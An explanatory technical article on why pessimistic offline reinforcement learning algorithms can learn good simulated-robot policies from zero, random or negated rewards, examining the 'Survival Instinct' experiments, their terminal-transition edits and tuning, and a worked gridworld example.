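# Why pessimistic offline reinforcement learning can succeed with wrong or random rewards

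## Offline reinforcement learning and why it is pessimistic

Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and its rewards, without further interaction with the environment. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) took recordings of a simulated one-legged robot whose task is to hop forward as fast as possible without falling, replaced every reward with its negative, and applied offline RL. The robot still learned to hop, and policies trained on such corrupted rewards often performed better than the policies that produced the recordings.

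Most modern offline algorithms give a low value to whatever is missing from the recordings. This precaution begins to explain why maximizing negated rewards doesn't necessarily produce about the worst hopper the algorithm can find, even though one would expect it to.

### The decision problem and the data

The usual model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount $\gamma$ with $0 \le \gamma < 1$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For the hopping robot, the state contains the positions and velocities of its joints, and the action is the torques on them.

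A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onward, and the Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the first action is fixed to be $a$. The two obey a recursion, the Bellman equation:

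$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[V^\pi(s')\right].$$

Most algorithms estimate values by applying this equation repeatedly, using their current estimate for the next state to update their estimate for the present one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

An offline dataset is a collection of transitions $(s, a, r, s')$, each consisting of a state, the action taken there, the reward, and the next state. The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced them, and $\mu(s,a)$ is the resulting distribution of state-action pairs. The simplest way to use this data is behaviour cloning (BC), which ignores the rewards and trains a model to reproduce the recorded actions. Offline RL tries to find a policy better than the behaviour policy. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement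 Learning in Large State Spaces*, suggest that this would be useful in adaptive clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education, because people are part of the environment, accurate simulators are hard to build, and free experimentation can do harm.

### Why high estimates mislead

The basic difficulty appears even in a problem with one state, where only each action's average reward matters. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the data contain three actions.

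| Action | Times recorded | Mean recorded reward | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| B | 200 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| C | 3 | 0.90 | 0.12 |

A learner that picks the action with the highest mean picks C based on only three draws. The true average of C might be 0.3, and the learner could not detect the mistake from the data. This kind of mistake becomes more likely with more actions, because among many barely tried actions a few will look excellent by luck, and the learner will pick one of those.

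The last column shows the remedy. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true average lies within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the recorded mean with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $n$ is the number of recordings. For $\delta = 0.05$, this margin is 0.04 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.78 for C. Subtracting the margin from the recorded mean gives a lower confidence bound, and a learner that maximizes this bound picks A.

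Jiang and Xie show what this rule buys. Write $R(a)$ for the true average of an action, $R^-(a)$ for its lower bound, $a^*$ for the best action and $\hat a$ for the chosen one. As long as the bounds hold, $R(\hat a) \ge R^-(\hat a) \ge R^-(a^*)$, and therefore

$$R(a^*) - R(\hat a) \le R(a^*) - R^-(a^*).$$

The loss is at most the amount by which the learner underestimates the best action, so uncertainty about the other actions does not affect this bound. If A is truly best, the loss is below 0.09. If C is truly best, the learner does not choose it, but the same argument with A in place of $a^*$ shows that the learner still does nearly as well as A or better. The learner is pessimistic, meaning that it uses a low estimate for the value of actions with little data and so avoids them.

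An online learner can be optimistic, because it can try C a few more times and find out whether a high estimate is right. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes how the error grows offline when decisions come in sequence. Training pushes the policy towards actions with high Q-values, including unrecorded actions whose Q-values are high only by mistake. The Bellman update then uses those values as targets for earlier states, which spreads the error backward, and the learner gets no new experience to correct it.

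### Data support and coverage

The data support is the set of state-action pairs to which $\mu$ gives positive probability. A policy is in-support if all its trajectories stay entirely inside that set. Choosing a recorded action whenever one is available is not enough, because that action may lead to a state with no recorded actions.

No algorithm can be expected to find a good policy if the data contain no trace of what that policy does. The usual way to state the requirement is single-policy coverage. Let $d^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that the optimal policy $\pi^*$ spends at a pair. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define the coefficient

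$$C^* = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

If the optimal policy spends 10% of its time at a state-action pair that makes up 1% of the data, $C^*$ is at least 10. It approaches 1 when the data look like the optimal policy's own behaviour, and it is infinite if the optimal policy ever visits a pair outside the support of the data. Li and colleagues assume that $C^*$ is finite.

Without pessimism, the standard guarantees need all-policy coverage, which means a bounded ratio for every policy the learner might consider, because any of them might mistakenly look good. This requirement is often unrealistic. Jiang and Xie give the example of a decision tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different place. With two actions and 30 steps, there are more than a billion paths, and the worst ratio is also more than a billion for any dataset. With pessimism, the data only need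 to cover the policy that the learner wants to compete with. That policy need not be optimal, since the guarantee holds against any policy that the data cover well.

### Forms of pessimism

The bandit rule carries over most directly as a penalty on rarely recorded actions. In the version that Chi and colleagues present, the learner repeats the update

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \max\{\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, \hat P_{s,a}\hat V - b(s,a),\; 0 \,\}$$

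until the values settle. Here $\hat P_{s,a}\hat V$ is the estimated average value of the next state, and the penalty $b(s,a)$ shrinks as the count of the pair grows. For a pair that never occurs in the data the penalty is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest value possible, so the estimate drops to zero, the smallest. The recursion passes this on: a common action that leads to a state without recordings gets a low value too. Li and colleagues trace what they call the survival instinct, an incentive to stay within the data support over the long term, to this kind of effect.

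Counting visits works for small tables of states and has no obvious equivalent for a neural network reading joint angles. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the algorithm of Kumar and colleagues, does without counts. It adds to the usual training loss the term

$$\alpha \left( \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)] \right),$$

which lowers the values of actions the current policy prefers and raises the values of recorded actions. Where the policy agrees with the data $\mathcal{D}$ the two pressures cancel; where it drifts towards unrecorded actions only the downward one is left. For a large enough $\alpha$, the estimated value of the policy is provably below its true value with high probability.

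Other algorithms apply pessimism to a policy as a whole. Many Q-functions fit the recorded transitions about equally well but disagree elsewhere. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) evaluates each policy using whichever of these functions gives it the lowest value at the starting state. Its practical algorithm, PSPI, repeatedly computes this worst-case function for the current policy and shifts the policy towards actions to which that function assigns high values.

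Adversarially trained actor critic (ATAC), the algorithm behind the hopper result, changes what the worst case is about. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy (the actor) against a Q-function (the critic), and they choose the critic $f$ to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)] + \beta\, \mathcal{E}_\mu(\pi, f).$$

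The first term is the policy's estimated advantage over the recorded actions. The second, $\mathcal{E}_\mu$, measures how badly $f$ violates the Bellman equation on the data. The critic is the function, among those roughly consistent with the data, that makes the policy look worst relative to the behaviour policy. Copying the behaviour policy makes the first term zero for any $f$, so the policy that does best against its critic is never worse than the behaviour policy, for any $\beta \ge 0$, provided that the model classes can represent the behaviour policy and the true Q-functions. At $\beta = 0$, the objective no longer depends on the rewards and resembles behaviour cloning.

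Implicit Q-learning (IQL), introduced by Kostrikov, Nair and Levine in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), never evaluates actions outside the dataset, so it does not lower any values. It estimates a state's value by an upper expectile of the values of the recorded actions, a kind of average that leans towards the better ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says the expectile parameter controls optimism within the data support. At 0.5 the estimate is the mean value of the recorded actions, and near 1 it approaches the value of the best one. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those whose value exceeds the state's average. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) explains that another parameter moves this last step between copying the behaviour policy and acting greedily.

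Whether IQL counts as pessimistic depends partly on how the term is defined. Li and colleagues list it among methods that keep the policy close to the behaviour policy, which they treat as a form of pessimism, but elsewhere they say that it lacks explicit pessimism. Keeping the policy close to the behaviour policy is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Jiang and Xie point out that the common penalty on the log-ratio between learned and recorded action probabilities applies to each step separately, while the ratios multiply along a trajectory. A policy that makes each of 100 actions just 1.1 times as likely as in the data makes the whole sequence almost 14,000 times as likely.

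The Decision Transformer (DT) has no value estimates to lower, so it has no explicit pessimism, and any tendency to stay near the data comes from imitation. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) treat a trajectory as a sequence, much as a language model treats text. They train a transformer to predict the next action from past states, past actions and the return still to come. At test time the user specifies a high return, and the model outputs the actions that went with such returns in the data. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) therefore classes DT as return-conditioned supervised learning, separate from methods built on the Bellman equation.

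### How far the theory reaches

For MDPs with a finite number of states $S$, the question of how much data is needed is nearly settled. Chi and colleagues report that the penalty method finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal from about $S C^* / ((1-\gamma)^3 \varepsilon^2)$ transitions, up to logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. The number of transitions needed therefore grows in proportion to $C^*$, which is larger when coverage is poorer. Steier (2025) writes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that when $C^*$ is infinite, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

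Large state spaces are harder, since coverage alone no longer suffices. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, tabulates which combinations of assumptions make the problem solvable with a reasonable amount of data. Single-policy coverage is enough if transitions and rewards are linear in known features, but not if one knows only that the function class can represent the value function of a single policy. Jiang and Xie note that PSPI's search for a worst-case function is difficult to carry out with neural networks, and that practical versions use ordinary step-by-step value updates instead, which breaks the guarantee. The deep-learning programs used in experiments apply the idea of pessimism without the theorems' full guarantees.

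These guarantees also concern performance on whatever reward the dataset contains. If the rewards are negated, the learned policy is guaranteed to score nearly as well on the negated task as any policy the data cover, but it isn't guaranteed to hop.

### The benchmarks

Li and colleagues ran their experiments on two standard collections of simulated tasks. D4RL ("Datasets for Deep Data-Driven Reinforcement Learning") supplies recordings of three robots learning to move. Hopper has one leg, walker2d has two, and halfcheetah is a two-legged runner. Hopper and walker2d episodes end early when the robot reaches a bad state, such as a fall, whereas every halfcheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps. Each robot has five datasets. "Random" comes from an untrained policy, "medium" from a partly trained one, and "expert" from a near-optimal one. "Medium-expert" mixes the last two, and "medium-replay" holds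 the varied experience gathered while training the medium policy. D4RL normalizes scores so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

Meta-World is a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as pressing a button, closing a drawer or inserting a peg. Li and colleagues generated their own data for 15 of these tasks, using the scripted controllers that come with the benchmark. For each task they recorded 10 trajectories of the controller as written and 100 with random noise added to it, cutting off unsuccessful attempts after 500 steps. They measured the success rate on 50 goals absent from the training data.

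## What happens when the rewards are zero, random or negated

Li and colleagues trained ATAC, PSPI, IQL, CQL and the Decision Transformer on all 15 D4RL and all 15 Meta-World datasets, using the true rewards and then zero, random and negated ones. They repeated each combination with ten random seeds and scored every final policy by the true reward over 50 episodes. In total they trained about 16,000 agents, about 7,000 of them only to choose settings. On the paper's project page, *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, they report seeing the effect to varying degrees in most of these experiments. Shin, Dragan and Brown had earlier noticed that one offline algorithm could learn good D4RL policies from zero or random rewards.

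### What each wrong reward tests

With zero rewards, every policy has the same return, so any preference for one policy over another must come from the algorithm and the data.

For the random rewards, Li and colleagues drew a separate number between 0 and 1 for each recorded transition. This tests whether accidental differences in reward mislead the learner, since a neural network can partly memorize such noise. The random rewards still favor longer episodes, however, because every step adds one half on average.

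Negation is the harshest test, because the rewards now point away from the task. The true reward for the hopper is

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{upright}] + \frac{\Delta x}{\Delta t} - 0.001\,\|\tau\|^2,$$

where $\Delta x / \Delta t$ is forward speed and $\tau$ is the torque on the joints. The robot earns one point for every step it stays up, more for speed, and loses a little for effort. After negation it loses a point for every step it stays up and loses more the faster it goes. An online learner with this reward would do best by falling over at once, or by hopping backward if it could learn how. The halfcheetah has no bonus for staying up, so negation mainly favours running backward.

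### Results on the three moving robots

The table gives ATAC's normalized scores on five of the datasets, averaged over the ten seeds.

| Dataset | Behaviour policy | BC | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 82.7 | 103.0 | 105.9 | 96.8 | 93.6 | 72.7 |
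| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On hopper-medium, policies trained on the three wrong rewards all score about 40 points higher than behaviour cloning, and also higher than the policy trained on the true reward. Episode length explains most of this. The behaviour policy stays up for 457 steps on average and the true-reward policy for 808, while the wrong-reward policies last almost exactly the maximum of 1,000 steps. Per 100 steps, the true-reward policy collects about 10.5 points and the others between 9.2 and 9.4. The true-reward policy seems to hop a little faster than the wrong-reward policies but fall more often.

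This dataset is the most favourable of the 15. Across all the datasets and the three wrong rewards, ATAC beats behaviour cloning in 31 of 45 comparisons, sometimes by less than a point. It beats its own true-reward score in only seven, all on hopper data. A reader who has seen only the hopper videos would therefore overestimate how often ATAC does as well with a wrong reward as with the true one.

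The medium-replay data contain many ways to stay upright, and a hopper trained on them with the negated reward can survive but still score poorly. ATAC's hopper lasts 910 steps, but its score is less than half of what the true reward gives. PSPI's hopper stays up for all 1,000 steps and scores 31.0 with every seed. One point per upright step adds up to 1,000 over a full episode, which is about 31 on D4RL's scale for this robot, so the policy has probably learned to stand still. With the true reward, PSPI's hopper also lasts 1,000 steps but scores 101.4. Survival alone is worth less than a third of the expert score, and the learner needs the true reward, or narrower data, to get the rest.

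Something similar happens with the medium-expert mixtures. With negated rewards, ATAC scores 41.0 on halfcheetah-medium-expert and 41.4 on halfcheetah-medium, which contains only the weaker policy. For walker2d, both scores are 72.7. For PSPI and CQL, the two halfcheetah scores are also within a point of each other. Given rewards that were higher for slower running, the algorithms apparently learned the slower of the two recorded behaviours. The rewards still influenced which behaviour the algorithms learned, but only among those in the data, so they had little effect when the data contained only one kind.

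Halfcheetah episodes are all equally long, so an agent cannot improve its score by staying up longer. On halfcheetah-medium, ATAC scores 51.2 with the true reward and between 41.4 and 43.1 with the wrong rewards, which is close to behaviour cloning at 42.2. Li and colleagues call this an imitation-like effect. But on halfcheetah-medium-expert, ATAC scores more than 20 points below behaviour cloning even with the zero reward.

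On the expert datasets walker2d-expert and halfcheetah-expert, nearly every combination of algorithm and reward scores close to the expert. This is expected, because the data contain almost only expert behaviour, so these results mostly confirm that the algorithms stay near the data. Datasets from weaker policies give better evidence that learning can succeed with wrong rewards, because the learner has to improve on the behaviour in the data.

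### Results on the robot-arm tasks

In Meta-World, a good policy finishes quickly, but negated and random rewards favor longer episodes. Li and colleagues shifted the true reward to lie between −1 and 0, so each further step lowers the total reward until the arm reaches its goal. Negated rewards therefore lie between 0 and 1, as the random ones do, and each further step raises the total.

With random rewards, failed attempts can have higher recorded returns than successes because they last longer. If the rewards average 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.998, the value Li and colleagues used, a success after 100 steps has a discounted return of about 45, while a failure that runs to the 500-step limit has a return of about 158. A learner that compared only these returns would learn to delay finishing the task. Li and colleagues write that to prefer the success, an algorithm must be pessimistic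 about what follows the time limit and must carry that low estimate back over a long horizon.

ATAC often managed this. The table gives its success rates on new goals, in per cent.

| Task | BC | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| peg-insert-side | 58 | 82 | 88 | 83 | 92 |
| reach | 59 | 86 | 81 | 83 | 81 |
| push | 19 | 48 | 48 | 34 | 27 |
| drawer-open | 88 | 72 | 35 | 41 | 69 |

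ATAC succeeds most clearly at peg insertion, where training with any of the wrong rewards beats behaviour cloning by at least 25 points and does at least as well as training with the true reward. Across all 15 tasks, ATAC beats behaviour cloning on nine with the true reward and on nine with the negated reward, though not the same nine. With zero rewards, it beats behaviour cloning on seven and ties on one.

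Pessimistic offline reinforcement learning does poorly on the drawer-open task. Li and colleagues explain such cases by noting that ATAC and PSPI do worse than behaviour cloning on drawer-open, bin-picking and box-close even with the true reward, perhaps because they overfit or because value updates over hundreds of steps are hard to optimize. This explains the drop from 88 per cent with behaviour cloning to 72 per cent with the true reward. It doesn't explain the further drop to 35 per cent with zero rewards, especially as the negated reward, which is more misleading, gives 69 per cent.

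Instability may be part of the explanation. On window-open, ATAC succeeds 51 per cent of the time with the true reward, with a standard error of 13 points, and 100 per cent of the time with the negated one. This difference is not good evidence that negating the reward helps, and the overall pattern across tasks is more reliable than any single comparison.

### Terminal transitions

In both benchmarks, Li and colleagues edited the terminal transitions, which are the recorded steps that end an episode. These edits affect what the experiments can establish.

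"Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" removes the steps in which the robot falls from the hopper and walker2d data, but only when training with wrong rewards. In the paper's theory, a terminal mark means that the episode stays in an end state forever, which amounts to a safe place inside the data. A robot could then stay within the data by falling. Erasing the mark and keeping the step would not work, because D4RL stores a meaningless placeholder as the next state after a fall.

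The main comparison therefore changes both the rewards and whether the data include terminal transitions. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues reran ATAC, PSPI, IQL and CQL with the true rewards but without the terminal transitions. These runs, shown in the third column below, are the proper baseline for the wrong rewards.

| Dataset and algorithm | True, endings kept | True, endings removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
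|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-random, ATAC | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| hopper-medium, ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| walker2d-medium, CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| hopper-expert, CQL | 101.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 66.0 |
| walker2d-medium-expert, IQL | 111.0 | 28.0 | 106.2 | 71.5 | 70.7 |

Most of the large advantage that zero, random and negated rewards appear to have over the true reward on hopper-random comes from removing the falls from the data. An untrained hopper falls after about 22 steps, so this edit removes roughly one recorded step in 22. With the true reward, the edit raises ATAC's score from 5.6 to 18.8 and lengthens its episodes from 79 steps to 567. PSPI's score rises from 7.2 to 17.1. After the edit, only the negated reward remains clearly ahead of the true reward.

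A likely reason is that the edit makes falling look worse. With the ending in place, the learner treats the future after a fall as worth exactly zero. Without it, a fall leads to states outside the data, where a pessimistic estimate can be far below zero. In the settings that Li and colleagues used for ATAC and PSPI, the training targets can go as low as −200.

On hopper-medium the correction is smaller. The advantage over true rewards shrinks from 9.2 points to 5.9 for zero rewards and from 6.7 to 3.4 for negated rewards. The new baseline has a standard error of 2 points. On the other hopper and walker2d datasets, ATAC's true-reward score changes by at most about five points. Li and colleagues conclude that ATAC and PSPI perform similarly with and without terminal transitions, which is fair for most datasets but not for hopper-random.

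In the ablation, removing terminal transitions alone, with every reward still correct, lowers CQL's score on walker2d-medium from 81.4 to 2.1. Its scores with zero and random rewards are about the same, at 2.0 and 1.2. Li and colleagues write in their main text that CQL with wrong rewards fails almost completely on the walker2d datasets, but their ablation shows that wrong rewards do not cause this failure. They suggest that the networks that supply CQL's and IQL's training targets become less stable without terminal signals.

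IQL has the same problem. On walker2d-medium-expert, removing the endings lowers its score with correct rewards from 111.0 to 28.0, and it then scores much higher with any of the wrong rewards. Removing the endings disturbs the algorithm so much that the effect of the rewards is hard to isolate, so this evidence is a poor basis for calling IQL either sensitive or robust to them.

Li and colleagues did not train on wrong rewards with the falls left in the data. With negated rewards, the agent would probably learn to fall, since falling would end the penalties and the data would include examples of it. On the project page, Li and colleagues call the hopper-medium data safe because each recording stops when the robot is about to fall. That is true of the edited data, but the original recordings include the final step.

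In Meta-World, Li and colleagues made the opposite edit, changing the environment so that an episode ends when the arm reaches its goal and marking the last state as terminal. A success then counts as a state where the learner can stay forever, while a failed attempt is cut off after 500 steps. They state that the original environment has no such termination signal, that all its trajectories would last 500 steps, and that such data would not in general favour good policies.

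The edits removed endings that meant failure and added endings that meant success. Li and colleagues disclose both changes, which follow from the conditions of the theory. The changes are also defensible in practice, because people who collect data often stop recording when a robot is about to come to harm. But on 25 of the 30 datasets, the experiments test a prediction under conditions arranged to suit it, so they are weaker evidence of what happens when someone downloads the original files and makes the rewards wrong. Only the five halfcheetah datasets needed no edits, and there, agents trained on the wrong rewards performed at best about as well as imitation.

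### Tuning on the true reward

Each value-based algorithm has one or two settings that control its pessimism. For every dataset and reward label, Li and colleagues tried up to four combinations of these settings, using two seeds on D4RL and three on Meta-World. They kept the combination that scored highest on the true task and reported its results on ten new seeds.

The reported scores show how well an algorithm can do with a wrong reward after someone with access to the true reward has tuned its settings. Someone without the true reward cannot tune it this way. Someone who tuned using only the negated rewards would choose the settings that made the hopper perform worst.

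The selected values suggest that this help mattered. In ATAC, the tuned setting is $\beta$, the weight on consistency with the Bellman equation and hence on the rewards. With negated rewards, which were the most harmful, tuning chose 0.1, the smallest of the four available values, on 11 of the 15 D4RL datasets, giving the rewards the least weight possible in the search. With true rewards, it chose 0.1 on four.

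No single value would have worked in every case. On hopper-medium, Li and colleagues chose 100 for zero and random rewards and 1 for negated ones. They list every selected value but give scores only for those values, so it is unclear how much a wrong guess would lower the score. If ATAC did well on hopper-medium across the range from 0.1 to 100, the objection would be much weaker for that dataset.

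Li and colleagues compute the final scores on new seeds, so the scores are not just the luckiest runs of the search. This precaution matters because the selection is noisy. On hopper-medium-expert with random rewards, PSPI averaged 101.1 on the two tuning seeds and 58.8 on the ten new ones. They attribute the gap to the small number of tuning seeds.

They could also reply that they claim only that algorithms *can* learn well from wrong rewards if they are sufficiently pessimistic, and a search over pessimism settings is a reasonable way to look for that level. The comparison between true and wrong rewards is also fair, since both received the same tuning. But the experiments don't support the more practical hope that a user without good rewards could run a standard algorithm at its default settings and expect the same scores.

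### How the algorithms differ

Of the tested algorithms, ATAC and PSPI most consistently keep the hopper and walker upright, and they are also the two for which Li and colleagues prove a survival instinct. Missing episode endings hurt IQL and CQL on those robots, so a fairer ranking has to come from Meta-World and halfcheetah, where the endings are the same for every reward.

On Meta-World, IQL is more sensitive to the reward than ATAC. Its success rate at inserting a peg is 60 per cent with the true reward, 61 with zero rewards, 34 with random rewards and 11 with negated rewards. At opening a drawer, the corresponding rates are 93, 84, 73 and 52 per cent. ATAC's success rates do not follow this pattern on either task. IQL's decline is consistent with an algorithm that stays near the recorded actions but has no strong penalty for leaving the data later.

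CQL is hard to classify. It inserts the peg only 8 per cent of the time with the true reward, so its success rate can't fall much with a wrong one, and on several other tasks it never gets above 10 per cent. Li and colleagues also ran CQL with the deeper network and action distribution they used for ATAC. The results were similar overall, but some individual scores changed a lot. With true rewards, the score fell from 85.0 to 48.0 on hopper-medium and rose from 79.7 to 100.3 on hopper-medium-replay. The collapse on walker2d without terminal transitions appeared with both networks.

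The algorithms don't rank neatly by pessimism on halfcheetah-medium-expert either. With zero rewards, ATAC loses about half its score and IQL falls from 94.8 to 56.5, while CQL rises slightly, from 75.2 to 81.2. With negated rewards, all three score near 40.

The Decision Transformer fits the explanation least well. It has no value estimates to lower, yet it responds least to the rewards. The tuning objection doesn't apply, because Li and colleagues did not tune it. On hopper-medium, its four scores lie between 62.4 and 63.5. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, negating the rewards lowers ATAC's score from 91.5 to 41.0, but the Decision Transformer's only from 78.8 to 78.3. The main exception is hopper-medium-replay, where the Decision Transformer's score drops from 84.0 to between 60.7 and 68.8.

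At test time, Li and colleagues prompted the model with a return from the top tenth of the dataset, as measured by whatever rewards the data carried. In hopper-medium, the true return is almost proportional to episode length, so the shortest episodes have the highest returns when the rewards are negated. Li and colleagues were therefore in effect asking for an early fall, but the robot stayed up for 633 steps, compared with 630 under the true reward. The requested return evidently had little effect on the model's behavior on this dataset.

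Li and colleagues suggest that the Decision Transformer is insensitive to the rewards because it doesn't explicitly maximize returns. That is plausible, but it is a different explanation from the survival instinct. The Decision Transformer's results are weak evidence for their theory because a model that mostly imitates its data would behave the same way without any pessimism.

With zero rewards, the Decision Transformer still performs differently from ordinary behaviour cloning. The return it receives is always zero, so it can learn only from past states and actions, yet it scores 60.7 on hopper-medium-replay and 81.1 on halfcheetah-medium-expert, compared with 26.7 and 67.9 for behaviour cloning. One possible reason is its memory of the last 20 steps. In a dataset that mixes several policies, a model with memory can identify which policy it has been following and continue with it, while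 a model that sees only the present state averages over all of them. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation. Behaviour cloning does better on the peg task, scoring 58 per cent, while the Decision Transformer scores no more than 7 per cent under any reward.

### Later experiments

A later paper, *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), studies how to learn a reward from comparisons between pieces of recorded behaviour. Choi, Jung and colleagues needed data on which a bad reward leads to a bad policy, so they collected new recordings in Meta-World and in the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated robots. The recordings came mostly from the varied experience of online learners. They then trained IQL on this data with the true rewards and with rewards learned from comparisons.

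Their main results show how much the reward can matter on such data. With true rewards, IQL closes a box in 93 per cent of trials, but with a standard reward model fitted to 500 comparisons, it succeeds in 10 per cent. Its success rate for pressing a button from above falls from 88 to 10 per cent. A fitted reward is imperfect but isn't one of the three wrong rewards. Still, these drops are consistent with what Li and colleagues saw on the medium-replay datasets, where varied behaviour made the learner depend on its reward. The success rate for opening a drawer, however, only falls from 100 to 98 per cent.

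*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) also tests IQL, reporting its scores with all rewards set to zero and with the true rewards. For most tasks, the zero-reward score served as a lower bound and the true-reward score as an upper bound for policies with learned rewards. The paper also notes that on purely expert data, the reward has little effect on offline algorithms, which act like behaviour cloning.

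Newer algorithms have been tested under milder conditions. *Response to Reviewer snRz*, a page of additional results for the algorithm PARS, reports a test in which 30 per cent of the rewards carry uniform noise between −30 and 30. PARS outperforms RIQL, a variant of IQL designed for corrupted data, once its reward scale exceeds 100. But the other 70 per cent of the rewards are correct, and a learner may recover the task from them, so the result has little bearing on cases where every reward is wrong.

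Li and colleagues did not test any algorithm that learns a model of the environment, although their proofs cover several, or any dataset in which the learner sees camera images instead of joint positions. They acknowledge both gaps, and no one appears to have run either kind of test by the end of 2026. Images could plausibly change the result, because the learner would first have to recognize from pixels whether a situation resembles its data.

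## How pessimism makes a policy stay within the data

Li and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a problem small enough to work out by hand. An agent moves on a grid of 5 by 5 squares, some of which hold walls or lava. It faces one of four directions, and each action moves it one square forward or turns it left or right. It has 20 steps to reach a key. The reward is 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava, and −0.01 for every other action. After reaching the key, the agent stays there and receives no further reward. The best route reaches the key with the ninth action, for a total reward of 0.92.

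Li and colleagues' dataset contains 100 identical episodes that follow the best route and 400 identical episodes that run into lava. The failed episodes end at the lava, while the successful ones run for all 20 steps. Behaviour cloning takes the most frequently recorded action in each state, so it walks into the lava and scores −1.19. An offline algorithm called pessimistic value iteration (PEVI) scores 0.92 whether it learns from true, zero, random or negated rewards.

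### Working out the values

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, introduced PEVI for problems with a fixed number of steps. It subtracts a penalty like the one in the tabular update of Chi and colleagues, but it starts at the last step and works backward. If the data contain action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ a total of $n$ times, its estimated value is

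$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum \left[r + \hat V_{h+1}(s')\right] - \frac{\beta}{\sqrt n}.$$

The sum runs over the $n$ recordings, $\hat V_{h+1}(s')$ is the value of the best action in the next state, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. After step 20, all values are zero. An action missing from the data at step $h$ gets a floor value instead. Li and colleagues set this floor to the lowest return that the reward labels allow from step $h$ onward, minus $\beta$ for each remaining step and minus a further 1.

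Suppose that $\beta = 1$, all rewards are zero, and the third action of the failed route touches the lava. The route to the key has 20 recorded steps. Each occurs 100 times and carries a penalty of 0.1, so the route is worth −2. The failed route has only three recorded steps, each with a penalty of 0.05. But the recording stops at the lava, so the data contain no action for step 4, and the state there gets the floor value of −18. The recursion carries this value back to the start and subtracts the three penalties, so the failed route is worth −18.15.

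With negated rewards, the route to the key earns 0.01 eight times and then loses 1, for a total of −0.92. The failed route, which ends in the lava, earns 1.02. That is almost two points more, but the floor at step 4 is now −19, which far outweighs this advantage. The table gives the sums for all four kinds of reward, treating the two routes as separate from the first step.

| Rewards | Key route: rewards | Key route: penalties | Key route: value | Lava route: rewards | Lava route: penalties | Floor at step 4 | Lava route: value |
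|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.92 | −2.00 | −1.08 | −1.02 | −0.15 | −35 | −36.17 |
| Zero | 0 | −2.00 | −2.00 | 0 | −0.15 | −18 | −18.15 |
| Random (on average) | 10.00 | −2.00 | 8.00 | 1.50 | −0.15 | −18 | −16.65 |
| Negated | −0.92 | −2.00 | −2.92 | 1.02 | −0.15 | −19 | −18.13 |

The result depends on when the recorded episodes end. Pessimism keeps the agent on a route that the data cover to the end, and in this dataset only the good route is recorded for all 20 steps. If the failed episodes had also run for 20 steps, the lava route would be worth −1 under zero rewards, because it appears more often in the data, and the learner would choose it.

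### How low the floor must be

Moves in the grid are deterministic, so the count penalty is unnecessary, as Li and colleagues point out. Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves only the floor, and the negated rewards show how low it has to be. The worst possible return under these rewards is −1. If the learner also valued unrecorded states at −1, the lava route would be worth 1.02 − 1 = 0.02 and would beat the key route, which is worth −0.92. Li and colleagues subtract a further 1, which lowers the lava route to −0.98, so the key route wins by 0.06.

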